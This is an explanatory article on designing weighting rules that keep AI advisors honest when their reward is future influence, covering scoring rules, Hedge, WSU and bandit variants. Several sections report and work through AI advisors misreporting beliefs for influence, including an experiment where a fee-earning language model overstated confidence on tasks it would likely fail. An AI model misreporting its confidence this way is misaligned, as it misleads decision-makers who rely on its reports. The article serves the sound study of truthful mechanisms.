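# Eliciting honest reports from AI advisors whose reward is future influence

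## Advisors, beliefs and rewards: the basic setting

An AI advisor is a model that gives a prediction or a recommendation to someone who decides what to do with it. People who use such advisors often consult several, and over time they listen more to the ones that have done well. Each advisor therefore has a stake in its influence over later decisions as well as in being right. Research on the problem draws on the scoring of weather forecasts, the economics of reputation and online learning, the branch of computer science that studies repeated prediction with feedback. The common question is when an advisor gains influence by misreporting what it believes.

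Suppose a shipping firm asks two AI models every Monday for the probability that a port will close that week, and starts by weighting them equally. One reports 0.7 and the other 0.3, so the firm uses the average, 0.5. The port closes. The next Monday, the firm gives more weight to the model that came closer. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) gives a formula for this, in which a model's weight is proportional to exp(−ηS), where S is the sum of the model's past errors and η sets how sharply the weights react to them. With squared errors and η = 2, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31, and the same two reports would produce a combined forecast of 0.58.

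The accuracy of a combined forecast depends a good deal on how much weight each source gets. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, the plain average of four models had a mean squared error of 0.219, no better than the 0.217 of the best single model. Mixing in the price from a prediction market, where traders bet on the event, cut the error to 0.189 when the price had half the weight and to 0.179 when it had four fifths.

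### One round, step by step

Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no events. There are K advisors and T rounds, and each round runs much as Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, describe it:

1. Each advisor i forms a belief b_i, its own probability that the event will happen. Nobody else sees this number.
2. Each advisor states a report r_i, also between 0 and 1, which may differ from b_i.
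3. The aggregator, the person or program that combines the reports, computes the forecast c = w_1·r_1 + … + w_K·r_K. The weights w_i sum to one. Alternatively the aggregator draws one advisor at random, with probability w_i, and adopts its report.
4. The outcome arrives, y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if not, and each advisor incurs a loss, here (r_i − y)².
5. The aggregator sets new weights on the basis of the old weights, the reports and the outcome.

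In a harder version the aggregator consults only one advisor per round and never learns what the others would have reported.

The classical model of prediction with expert advice treated an expert's prediction as data, with no separate belief behind it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, separated belief from report because real forecasters have reputations to protect. Their main example is FiveThirtyEight, which weighted pollsters by past performance and published the ratings, so a pollster with a low rating could lose business. They also cite weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public dislikes unexpected rain.

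### Scoring rules that reward stating one's belief

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of report and outcome. The rule is proper if an advisor that states its belief expects a score at least as high as any other report would bring, and strictly proper if every other report brings less. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's score, in the form where higher is better, is

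S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

Many authors drop the "1 minus" and treat lower as better, as *ForecastGym* does. The incentive is the same.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line of algebra, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, also use. An advisor with belief b expects y = 1 with probability b, so its expected squared error is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

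The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the report. The term (r − b)² is zero when r = b and positive otherwise. For an advisor with a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, reporting 0.9 gives 0.75, and reporting 1 gives 0.70.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the loss is the absolute error |r − y|, an advisor that believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that under this loss the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever the advisor thinks more likely, and they note that FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

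Properness also assumes that the advisor cares about its average score and not about the spread. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an honest report pays an analyst 93.75 if a project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. These payments equal a Brier score times 100 for a belief of 0.75. Under the same rule, a report of 0.5 would pay 75 whether or not the project succeeds, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would choose it. Most of the theory on influence leaves out risk aversion and assumes that advisors maximise expected weight.

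### Paying with weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each advisor cares about its raw weight, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In their model, the aggregator multiplies this raw weight by a function of the advisor's report and the outcome, and honest reporting is the advisor's best strategy exactly when that function is a proper scoring rule.

Freeman and colleagues object that an advisor's influence is its share of the total weight, not its raw weight, since doubling everyone's raw weight leaves the combined forecast unchanged. That share depends on how the other advisors did. Suppose, for illustration, that an advisor's new weight is its Brier score divided by the sum of all scores. An advisor that scores 0.75 gets 75% of the weight if its only rival scores 0.25, but 50% if the rival also scores 0.75. Scoring 0.1 higher would add 2.3 percentage points of weight against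 the weaker rival and 3.1 against the stronger one.

This invalidates the proof above, which assumes that a tenth of a point is worth the same in every outcome. When the rivals' scores depend on the outcome, so does the value of a point, and an advisor may gain by scoring slightly better in the outcome where points are worth more and slightly worse in the other. Freeman and colleagues show that advisors can manipulate multiplicative weights, the standard family of updating rules, in this way even with squared error.

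A related difficulty appears when an agent earns both a proper score and a benefit from being selected. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that a proper score makes truthful reporting optimal when it is the agent's only payoff. Exaggerating by 0.05 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, and being selected may easily be worth more than that.

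### Incentive compatibility, regret and the advisor's horizon

An updating rule is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if an advisor maximises its expected weight, calculated from its own belief, by reporting that belief. Freeman and colleagues require this to hold for every belief, every set of reports from the other advisors and every history. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, call a rule strictly truthful if the honest report is the only one that maximises expected weight. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) guarantees only approximate truthfulness.

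An aggregator that never changed its weights would satisfy truthfulness but learn nothing, so the aggregator must also have low regret. Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor in hindsight. A rule is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. For example, if total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per round.

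Regret has two versions, because "the best advisor" may refer to reports or to beliefs:

- against reports: Σ ℓ(c, y) − min_i Σ ℓ(r_i, y)
- against beliefs: Σ ℓ(c, y) − min_i Σ ℓ(b_i, y)

Here ℓ is the loss, and the sums run over all rounds. Freeman and colleagues call the belief version strategic regret; Komiyama and colleagues call it belief regret. The belief and report versions are equal under an incentive-compatible rule. Otherwise they can differ greatly, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers show for the weighted majority algorithm, which picks the answer with more weight behind it. With absolute loss, the algorithm's long-run loss is at most about twice that of the best advisor's reports, but it can be four times that of the best advisor's beliefs. In the bad case, two advisors always report 0 and 1, and the algorithm is wrong in every round. One of the advisors is wrong in at most half the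 rounds, and whenever it is wrong, its belief is close to one half. Its beliefs, which the aggregator never sees, therefore have only about half the loss of its reports.

An advisor's incentives also depend on how far ahead it looks. A myopic advisor cares only about its weight in the next round, which *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes as "taking the stage again". A forward-looking advisor cares about later rounds as well. Komiyama and colleagues model both types by supposing that, in round t, advisor i attaches a value α_i(t′) ≥ 0 to being selected in each later round t′ and maximises the sum of these values multiplied by its chances of selection. For a myopic advisor, only the next round has a positive value. For an entrant in a contest with a single prize at the end, only the last round does. To cover all such advisors, a rule must make honesty optimal for each later round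 separately. This is also sufficient, because a report that maximises every term maximises any weighted sum of them. Rules that are truthful for myopic advisors often fail to meet this condition.

### Three ways influence becomes a reward

This setting assumes that the advisor wants influence. An AI model can come to have this want, or something that works like one, in at least three ways.

An operator may tell the model that it earns a reward when it is selected. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, gave a language model the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not the task succeeds. The user learns of a failure only after delegating and may then trust the agent less, so the agent has to weigh the immediate fee against its future reputation. The researchers told the model its true probability of success, which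 rules out honest error, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail.

Training can create the same incentive without any instruction. If developers reward answers that raters prefer, and raters prefer answers that sound confident, then an advisor earns more reward when its answers are chosen, and training makes them sound more confident. Arghal and colleagues remark that tuning on human feedback can produce such an objective without anyone designing it.

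Buyers can also keep the models that did well and drop the rest. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built Foresight Arena for this kind of market. AI agents forecast real events in rounds, and a public ledger permanently stores their scores. The rationale is that an agent without a verifiable record "cannot be trusted, licensed, or sold". The scores are proper, so an agent that wants the best expected score should state its belief, but this does not necessarily hold for an agent that needs to outscore the others.

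Two models both believe, correctly, that an event has a probability of 0.7. One always reports 0.7, while the other habitually reports 0.9. When the event happens, the exaggerator scores 0.99 and the honest model 0.91, so a buyer who keeps whichever model did better last week will keep the exaggerator 70% of the time, although its average score is lower (0.75 against 0.79). A long record would correct the mistake, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 resolved predictions. Neither model has a motive, and the habit may be an accident of training that the developer has never noticed. Searching the model's reasoning for signs of strategy would therefore find nothing.

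### Honesty and accuracy

An advisor is honest when it reports what it believes, and accurate when its belief is right. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two separately. They asked each model about a fact while pressuring it to lie, then asked again in neutral terms, and counted the neutral answer as the model's belief if it stayed consistent across repeated questions. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as compute increased (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that honesty can fall as accuracy rises.

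Definitions of honesty that suit plain statements of fact are too coarse for forecasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as honest if it names the value that the agent thinks most probable. An advisor that believes an outcome has probability 0.7 and reports 0.95 meets this definition, because the report still points to the likelier outcome. In this setting it counts as a misreport, and most of the distortion that influence encourages is similarly a matter of degree.

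Measuring honesty requires some access to the advisor's belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Experimenters therefore supply the belief themselves, as in the fee experiment, or record what the model says when nothing is at stake. Arghal and colleagues also did the latter, using multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, the model gave a mean confidence of 0.822 but answered only 72.6% of the questions correctly, a gap of 0.096 without any incentive to exaggerate. When delegation was rewarded, the gap doubled to 0.192. Better calibration could in principle remove the original overconfidence, but the increase is a response to the reward.

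Scores cannot separate honest reports from exaggerated ones, because they depend only on reports and outcomes. Suppose an advisor believes an event has a probability of 0.7, but the true probability is 0.9. Exaggerating to 0.9 scores 0.91 on average, while honestly reporting 0.7 scores 0.87. An advisor that exaggerates here expects to lower its score, but raises it on average because its belief is wrong. The problem is worse for advice that no outcome settles. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct, so long as the evaluator would err on some cases outside the training set. The agent may instead have learned to say what the evaluator would accept.

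## Weighting advisors by track record

An aggregator that weights advisors by past accuracy needs a rule for turning each round's losses into new weights. The two standard rules are multiplicative weights and Hedge. Both give every advisor a raw weight u_i, which starts at 1, and multiply it after each round by a factor that falls as the advisor's loss ℓ_i rises:

- multiplicative weights: u_i ← u_i × (1 − ηℓ_i)
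- Hedge: u_i ← u_i × exp(−ηℓ_i)

The aggregator then divides each raw weight by the sum of all raw weights, which gives the shares w_i. The step size η sets how much a single round changes the weights. With η = 0.5, an advisor that has the maximum loss of 1 keeps 50% of its raw weight under multiplicative weights and 61% under Hedge. With η = 0.01, it keeps about 99% under either rule, since 1 − ηℓ is the first-order approximation of exp(−ηℓ). The shipping firm's formula was Hedge with η = 2, which updates the weights very quickly.

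Both rules are popular because their regret is bounded. If η is about √(ln K / T), regret is at most of the order of √(T ln K), whatever the outcomes and however bad most of the advisors are. With squared error, Hedge can achieve a tighter bound. If the aggregator averages the reports and tunes η suitably, regret stays below a fixed multiple of ln K however long the process runs. Both bounds measure regret relative to the advisors' reports, so they apply to their beliefs only if the advisors report honestly, which depends on their incentives under the rule.

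### If advisors care about raw weight

If advisors care about raw weight, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume, multiplicative weights with squared error gives them no reason to misreport, because its updating factor is a proper score. Colluding does not help them either, because a group's total raw weight is the sum of its members' raw weights, which is largest when each member is honest.

The difficulty appears when the aggregator's loss is the absolute error. If it also updates weights by absolute error, advisors round their reports to 0 or 1. If it updates by a proper score instead, advisors report honestly, but the weights then measure something other than absolute error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that this mismatch causes lasting additional loss. Their construction works as follows for the Brier score.

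In one example, three honest advisors report over 900 rounds. For the first 800, A reports 0.5, B reports 0 and C reports 1. The aggregator adopts the answer with more weight behind it, and the outcome is always the opposite, so B and C alternate being wrong. Each advisor accumulates an absolute loss of 400, but A's squared loss is 0.25 per round while the others average 0.5, so A ends up with the most weight. In the last 100 rounds A reports 1, B reports 0, C reports 0.5, and the event never happens. A's lead is large enough that the aggregator follows A to the end. The aggregator is therefore wrong in all 900 rounds, while B's loss is still 400. An aggregator that chooses its answer at random in proportion to the weights is wrong at least half the time in each round, so its expected loss is at least 450. That is at least 12.5% more than B's loss, and the percentage does not shrink if the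 whole sequence is made longer.

The general theorem is that when the loss is absolute error, no algorithm, randomised or not, has vanishing regret against beliefs if it uses a truthful rule of this weight-updating kind. The same holds for untruthful rules if an advisor's best report either varies continuously with its belief or does not always rise with it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers' best guarantee is a long-run loss of at most 2.62 times that of the best advisor. Their algorithm updates weights by the Brier score and rounds the combined forecast to 0 or 1 when it is within 0.382 of either.

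The paper's simulations are more encouraging. Ten simulated advisors switched at random between an informed and an uninformed state. After 200,000 rounds, the truthful rules had a total loss about 1.003 times that of the best advisor. The standard rule's loss was still 1.14 times the best advisor's when advisors rounded their reports. In these simulations, using a proper score instead of absolute error added almost no loss, but provoking misreports still did. A designer who cares about absolute error would therefore still have good reason to set weights by squared error.

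### What dividing by the total does

Once advisors care about their share, squared error is no longer enough. The example that Freeman and colleagues use has K advisors with equal weights, of whom all but one report 0. The remaining advisor believes that the event has a probability of 0.5. Let K = 3 and η = 0.5, and let the advisor report r. Its share under multiplicative weights will be

- (1 − 0.5(1 − r)²) / (2 − 0.5(1 − r)²) if the event happens
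- (1 − 0.5r²) / (3 − 0.5r²) if it does not

The denominators differ because the two rivals lose half their raw weight if the event happens and nothing if it does not. An honest report of 0.5 gives the advisor a share of 0.4667 if the event happens and 0.3043 if it does not, or 0.3855 on average. The best report is 0.533, which gives shares of 0.4712 and 0.3002, or 0.3857 on average. It raises the advisor's expected share by slightly less than 0.0002.

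To see which way an advisor will lean, write u for its own raw weight after the update and U for the combined raw weight of its rivals. Its share is u/(U + u), and a small increase in u raises the share at the rate

U / (U + u)²

In the example this rate is about 0.28 if the event happens and 0.24 if it does not, so the advisor reports a higher probability for the event than it believes. Setting the derivative of its expected share to zero shows that, at the best report, its reported odds r/(1 − r) equal its believed odds b/(1 − b) multiplied by the ratio of the two rates.

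The rate is highest when U = u, when the advisor holds half the total weight. An advisor facing many rivals holds far less than half, and raw weight is worth more to it when the rivals have done badly, so it shades its report towards the outcome that would lower their weights. With 100 advisors in the same example, the best report rises to 0.66, and the gain rises to 1.5% of the advisor's honest expected weight. With only two advisors, the bias reverses. If the event happens, the advisor already holds more than half the total and has less to gain from extra raw weight, so its best report is 0.49. The size and even the sign of the bias depend on what the rivals report, so assuming that advisors always exaggerate would not correct for it.

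A human forecaster would hardly bother to work out how to gain 0.0002, but training could still push a model toward reports that earn it. Some rules offer much larger gains.

### Bayesian averaging and fast updating

Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability an advisor gave to the outcome that occurred. Like squared error, it is strictly proper. With log loss and η = 1, Hedge multiplies each advisor's weight by exp(ln p) = p, which reproduces Bayes' rule. The weights then behave like the aggregator's probabilities that each advisor has the correct model. Many statisticians would regard this as the natural way to combine forecasts.

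It is also easy to exploit. Suppose an advisor has a weight of 0.01 and believes that an event has a probability of 0.6, while all the others report 0.5. If it is honest, its weight becomes

- 0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.0120 if the event happens
- 0.01 × 0.4 / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.0080 if it does not

If the advisor reports its true belief of 0.6, its expected weight is 0.0104. If it reports certainty instead, its weight becomes 0.0198 if it is right and zero if it is wrong, so its expected weight is 0.6 × 0.0198 = 0.0119. Lying therefore raises its expected weight by 14%, even though it makes its expected log loss infinite.

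Exponential weighting causes this exaggeration. An advisor that minimises its expected log loss should be honest, but this advisor maximises the expectation of exp(−loss), which is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. That expectation is linear in the report, so its maximum is at an end, and the advisor reports 1 whenever its belief is above the rivals' report and 0 whenever it is below. More generally, exp(−ηℓ) is a convex function of the loss, so varying losses yield a higher average weight than a steady loss with the same average. The advisor benefits from risk because it can gain a lot of weight but can lose only the small weight it already has.

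Slower updating weakens the effect because exp(−ηℓ) is almost linear in ℓ when η is small. The table gives the best report under Hedge for an advisor that believes the probability is 0.6, has rivals that report 0.5, and has too little weight to affect the total.

| Step size η | Best report, log loss | Best report, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.631 |
| 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.605 |

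Squared error works better because it cannot exceed 1, but Hedge distorts reports under either loss. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) point out in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that it would do so even if advisors cared only about their raw weight, before it is divided by the total. Multiplicative weights avoids this part of the problem by using the linear factor 1 − ηℓ, and distorts reports only because of the division.

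An operator who wants to drop a failing model within a few rounds needs a large η, which makes bluffing profitable. A small η, the theoretical recommendation for long sequences, nearly removes that incentive. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* proves that an advisor's best report under Hedge then differs from its belief by only about the order of 1/√T.

The result also depends on how the advisor values weight. So far it has valued a weight of 0.02 exactly twice as much as 0.01. Suppose instead that it values the logarithm of its weight, so that every doubling counts equally and a weight of zero is infinitely bad. Under Bayesian averaging,

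ln(new weight) = ln(old weight) + ln p − ln c

where p is the probability that the advisor gave to what happened and c is the probability that the combined forecast gave to it. The advisor now maximises the expected log score, which is proper, apart from its own small effect on c. In the example its best report is 0.599 instead of certainty. An advisor that already holds half the weight affects c a good deal and would report 0.57, which understates its belief. Logarithms of weights add up from round to round, so this is a plausible way to value weight for an advisor that cares about steady growth over a long period. An aggregator usually cannot tell which kind of advisor it has, and a rule that is safe only for one of them is a gamble.

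### A repair borrowed from betting

Freeman and colleagues found their repair in the literature on wagering mechanisms, where players stake money on their predictions and the mechanism redistributes the stakes according to accuracy. Lambert and colleagues had designed one in 2008, the weighted-score wagering mechanism. Let m_i be player i's stake, with all stakes summing to one, and let L be the average loss weighted by stakes, L = Σ m_j·ℓ_j. Player i receives

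m_i × (1 − ℓ_i + L)

Players make a profit if their loss is below the stake-weighted average and lose part of their stake if it is above. With stakes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average loss is 0.23 and the payments are 0.565, 0.309 and 0.126. Payments are never negative, and they always sum to one because the terms −ℓ_i and +L cancel when weighted by the stakes.

If each advisor stakes its current weight, the payments can serve as the next weights. They are already nonnegative and sum to one, so the aggregator doesn't have to normalize them, which is the step that allows manipulation under multiplicative weights.

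Used in this form, though, the mechanism moves weights too violently. An advisor with a third of the weight that is completely wrong while the rest are completely right falls to 1/9, and after a second such round to 1/81. It might take a very long time to recover. Freeman and colleagues therefore have each advisor stake only a fraction η of its weight and keep the rest. The result is Weighted-Score Update, or WSU:

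new w_i = w_i × (1 − η(ℓ_i − L))

The term in the inner brackets is the advisor's relative loss, its own loss minus the weighted average. With η = 0.1, the weight of the advisor in the example falls from 0.33 to 0.31 and then to 0.29. The rule looks almost the same as multiplicative weights, but it adjusts for the other advisors' performance by subtraction rather than division.

WSU is truthful for any proper loss between 0 and 1, and the proof is short. The average L contains the advisor's own loss, with weight w_i. Separating it out gives

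new w_i = w_i × (1 − η(1 − w_i)·ℓ_i + η·Σ_{j≠i} w_j·ℓ_j)

The last sum contains only the rivals' losses, which the advisor cannot affect. The other term is the advisor's own loss multiplied by −η(1 − w_i)·w_i, and this factor is the same whether or not the event happens. Maximising the expected weight is therefore the same as minimising the expected loss. With a proper loss, the advisor does this by reporting its belief, and it does not need to know what the others will report.

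In the earlier example with three advisors and η = 0.5, an advisor who honestly reports 0.5 has an expected weight of 0.3611 under WSU. Reporting 0.533, the best report under multiplicative weights, lowers this to 0.3610.

The proof covers one advisor acting alone and looking one round ahead. An advisor that looks further ahead can sometimes gain very slightly by misreporting under WSU.

### The regret bound

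Freeman and colleagues prove that the regret of WSU is at most 2√(T ln K), by following the weight of the advisor that turns out to be best. Let x_t be this advisor's relative loss in round t. Its weight starts at 1/K, and each round multiplies it by 1 − ηx_t. No weight can exceed one, so

(1/K) × (1 − ηx_1) × … × (1 − ηx_T) ≤ 1

Taking logarithms gives

Σ ln(1 − ηx_t) ≤ ln K

For any z up to 1/2, ln(1 − z) is at least −z − z². Applying this to each term, with η no larger than 1/2, gives

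−η·Σ x_t − η²·Σ x_t² ≤ ln K

The sum of the relative losses is the best advisor's total loss minus the aggregator's, so −Σ x_t is the regret. Each x_t² is at most 1. Dividing by η therefore gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT

The first term is the loss from learning slowly, and the second is the loss from reacting to noise. They are equal when η = √(ln K / T), which makes their sum 2√(T ln K). Because advisors report honestly under WSU, the bound applies to their beliefs as well as their reports.

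The calculation assumes the aggregator chooses one advisor at random, with probability proportional to weight. If it uses the weighted average of the reports instead, a convex loss such as squared error cannot rise, so the bound still holds. An aggregator that does not know T in advance can guess a horizon, then double the guess and restart with equal weights each time it reaches that horizon. This raises the bound to about 6.8√(T ln K) but does not change the incentives for the next round.

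WSU matches the best rate that any algorithm can achieve for general losses, even one whose advisors are honest regardless of incentives. Squared error is a special case in which Hedge's regret need not grow with T. Freeman and colleagues (2020) left open whether a truthful rule can match that, and *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) still listed the question as open.

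Mortazavi and colleagues noticed that WSU is identical to an earlier algorithm, ML-Prod, when all advisors have the same step size. ML-Prod's designers had not been thinking about incentives, so some learning rules already in use may be truthful by accident. An operator can test a rule by checking whether an advisor's new weight is a straight-line function of its loss, with a slope that does not depend on the outcome.

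### The NFL forecasting test

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's American football contest. Before each game, members of the public saw information about the two teams and gave a probability that one of them would win. Each season had 267 games. In 2018–19, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every game, and in 2019–20, 375 of 15,140 did. For each number of advisors K, the researchers drew ten groups of K forecasters from those with complete records and ran each algorithm 50 times on every group. They measured regret with squared error.

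WSU performed almost identically to multiplicative weights, whether the aggregator followed one forecaster or averaged them all. Hedge did better than both, as the theory for squared error predicts. The results for the second season were similar.

These measurements matter because the regret bound guarantees little over a single season. For five forecasters and 267 games, the bound is 41.5, or about 0.16 per game, while a forecaster who always reported 0.5 would lose only 0.25 per game. WSU-Aggr, the version that averages, did considerably better than its bound implies.

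The experiment does not test the effect of incentives. The algorithms processed recorded forecasts from people who did not know of them and could not respond to them. Every algorithm, including those that would give advisors a reason to misreport, received the same reports. The comparison shows that truthful algorithms are almost as accurate as multiplicative weights when reports are fixed, but it cannot show how much accuracy an aggregator gains when strategic advisors become honest. The forecasters were also competing for places on a public leaderboard, so their recorded forecasts may not have been their beliefs.

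### Hearing only the chosen advisor

Consulting every advisor in every round may be too expensive. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that pays a forecaster $1,000 to research a question. The forecasters it does not hire do no research and form no belief, so the agency has no other reports to compare with the one it bought. An operator who pays for each call to a large model may be in the same position. Learning theorists call this the bandit setting, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he just played.

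The usual remedy is to divide the chosen advisor's loss by its probability of being chosen and record a loss of zero for every other advisor. An advisor with a 2% chance of selection and a loss of 0.5 gets an estimated loss of 25 when chosen and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.5. But an estimate of 25 would make the advisor's weight negative under WSU with η = 0.1.

Freeman and colleagues solve this with WSU-UX (UX stands for "uniform exploration"). With a small probability γ, the aggregator ignores the weights and picks an advisor uniformly at random. This gives every advisor at least a γ/K chance of being picked, which limits the size of the estimates. Honesty remains optimal for the next round because advisors cannot affect the random part and the rest of the update is still linear in the loss.

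The tradeoff is that WSU-UX has a weaker regret guarantee than EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm. Its regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3)·(K ln K)^(1/3), whereas EXP3's is of the order of √T. If the number of rounds grows a thousandfold, the WSU-UX bound grows a hundredfold and the EXP3 bound about 32-fold. On the NFL data, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, which suggested that a better proof might close the gap between the bounds.

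Mortazavi and colleagues showed that no proof can give this algorithm a better regret bound. For every permitted choice of η and γ, they found a sequence of losses that forces regret of at least the order of T^(2/3) once T is large enough. In the difficult range of settings, the sequence involves two advisors, one of which is always wrong for the first 1% of rounds and always right afterwards. By the end of that first 1%, the aggregator rarely selects this advisor, so its estimated losses are usually zero and occasionally enormous. The regret has three parts, of the order of 1/η for slow learning, ηTK/γ for noise in the estimates and γT for the rounds spent on random choices. Lowering γ reduces the random choices but increases the noise, and lowering η reduces the noise but slows the learning, so the lowest achievable regret is of the order of T^(2/3).

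That left open whether another truthful rule could do better. In the same year, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) proved in *PRODuctive bandits* that several can. Their simplest fix keeps WSU-UX but multiplies the chosen advisor's loss by 1 − η/π before forming the estimate, where π is the probability that the aggregator selected that advisor. This reduces regret to the order of √(KT ln K). The paper is the published version of *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, which contains the details.

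The correction works because WSU is a linear approximation to Hedge that is poor when estimated losses are large. Adding the missing squared term would make it more accurate, but advisors could then gain by misreporting, because the new weight would no longer be a linear function of the loss. The factor 1 − η/π has roughly the same effect as the squared term, but advisors cannot exploit it because it depends on the selection probability π, which is set before they report.

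Another of their algorithms, LB-Prod, does not divide by the selection probability at all. The chosen advisor A loses weight in proportion to its actual loss, and every advisor, including A, gets some back:

new w_i = w_i × (1 − η(ℓ_A·[i = A] − λ_i)), where λ_i = w_i·w_A·ℓ_A / Σ w_j²

The bracket [i = A] is 1 for the chosen advisor and 0 for the rest. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the aggregator chooses the second advisor, that advisor's loss is 0.4, and η = 0.5. The new weights are 0.539, 0.254 and 0.206. The chosen advisor loses weight even though 0.4 may be a good result, because the aggregator has no other report to compare it with. The other advisors also lose weight when they are chosen, so over many rounds only those with above-average losses lose weight overall. Regret is of the order of √(KT ln T).

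A third variant, TS-Prod, removes the logarithmic factor from the worst-case regret bound. Its regret grows only like ln T when each advisor's losses come from a fixed distribution and one advisor is clearly best. Requiring truthfulness therefore does not make the bandit problem fundamentally harder when advisors are myopic, and the T^(2/3) rate was due to a flaw in one algorithm.

### Choosing a panel

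Many aggregators want several advisors at once. Sadeghi and Fazel study an aggregator that picks a panel of m advisors out of K in each round, while each advisor wants to be on the next panel. They consider two ways to value a panel:

- by the average accuracy of its members, 1 − (average loss)
- by whether at least one member is accurate, 1 − (product of the losses)

The product suits cases where only one advisor needs to be right. With a cache that holds m files, for example, it is enough for one advisor to predict which file the next user will request. A second advisor with the same strengths as the first adds little.

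One could treat every possible panel as a single advisor and run WSU on the panels. This gives advisors an incentive to report honestly, but choosing 5 advisors out of 100 would require about 75 million weights. Sadeghi and Fazel propose two methods that require less computation.

The simpler method, follow the perturbed leader, adds random noise to each advisor's total past loss and picks the m advisors with the lowest totals. It applies to panels valued by average accuracy, and its regret is of the order of √(T ln(K/m)). Because of the noise, a small change in an advisor's loss has nearly the same effect on its chance of being chosen, whichever outcome occurs. The method is still only approximately truthful. With Laplace noise, an advisor's best report is within 2/(η − 2) of its belief, where η is now the scale of the noise. The proof does not extend to Gaussian noise, whose tails fall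 off too fast.

The guarantee is weak for short sequences. With the recommended noise, 20 advisors, a panel of 5 and 284 rounds, it allows a report to differ from the belief by up to 0.16. The limit rises to 0.26 with 100 advisors, and would fall to 0.02 after 10,000 rounds with 20 advisors. The actual distortion may be much smaller.

The other method, online distorted greedy, runs m copies of WSU in parallel, one for each seat. Each copy's feedback depends on how much its choice adds to the seats filled before it. Sadeghi and Fazel prove that the method is exactly truthful, with regret of the order of √(mT ln K) + m ln K, so exact truthfulness increases the regret by a factor of about √m. When one accurate member is enough, the regret is measured against a fraction of the best panel's value. That fraction is between 63% and 100%, depending on how much the advisors overlap, and no efficient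 algorithm can guarantee a larger one.

The researchers compared the two methods on FiveThirtyEight's 2022–23 contest, which covered 284 games. Of the 9,982 forecasters, 274 had complete records. The methods had similar regret with panels of 5 chosen from 20 or from 100 forecasters. To allow for misreporting under the approximately truthful method, the researchers shifted each forecast by a random amount within the theoretical limit. This goes further than the earlier NFL test, but random shifts are as likely to be up as down, so they partly cancel out across a panel. Strategic advisors facing the same rivals might all shade their reports in the same direction, and averaging five such reports would not remove that error.

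## Picking a single winner

Weighting rules leave every advisor with some share of the influence, but contests often give everything to one entrant. Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm best predicted film ratings, and recruiters use Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, to find people to hire. The usual rule adds up each entrant's proper scores and picks the highest total, so an entrant with a good total gets nothing if someone else's is higher.

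*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* illustrates this problem using a single event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.75 for Alice, 0.99 for Bob and 0.19 for Charlie. If it doesn't happen, Bob's and Charlie's scores swap. Alice has the highest expected score, 0.75 against 0.59 for Bob and Charlie, but she cannot win because one of them always scores 0.99. If she reported 0 or 1 instead, her expected score would fall to 0.50, but she would win half the time.

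Any report above 0.9 or below 0.1 would serve Alice just as well. She would also report a number above 0.9 if her belief were 0.6 or 0.8, so the organiser would learn from her report only whether her belief is above or below one half.

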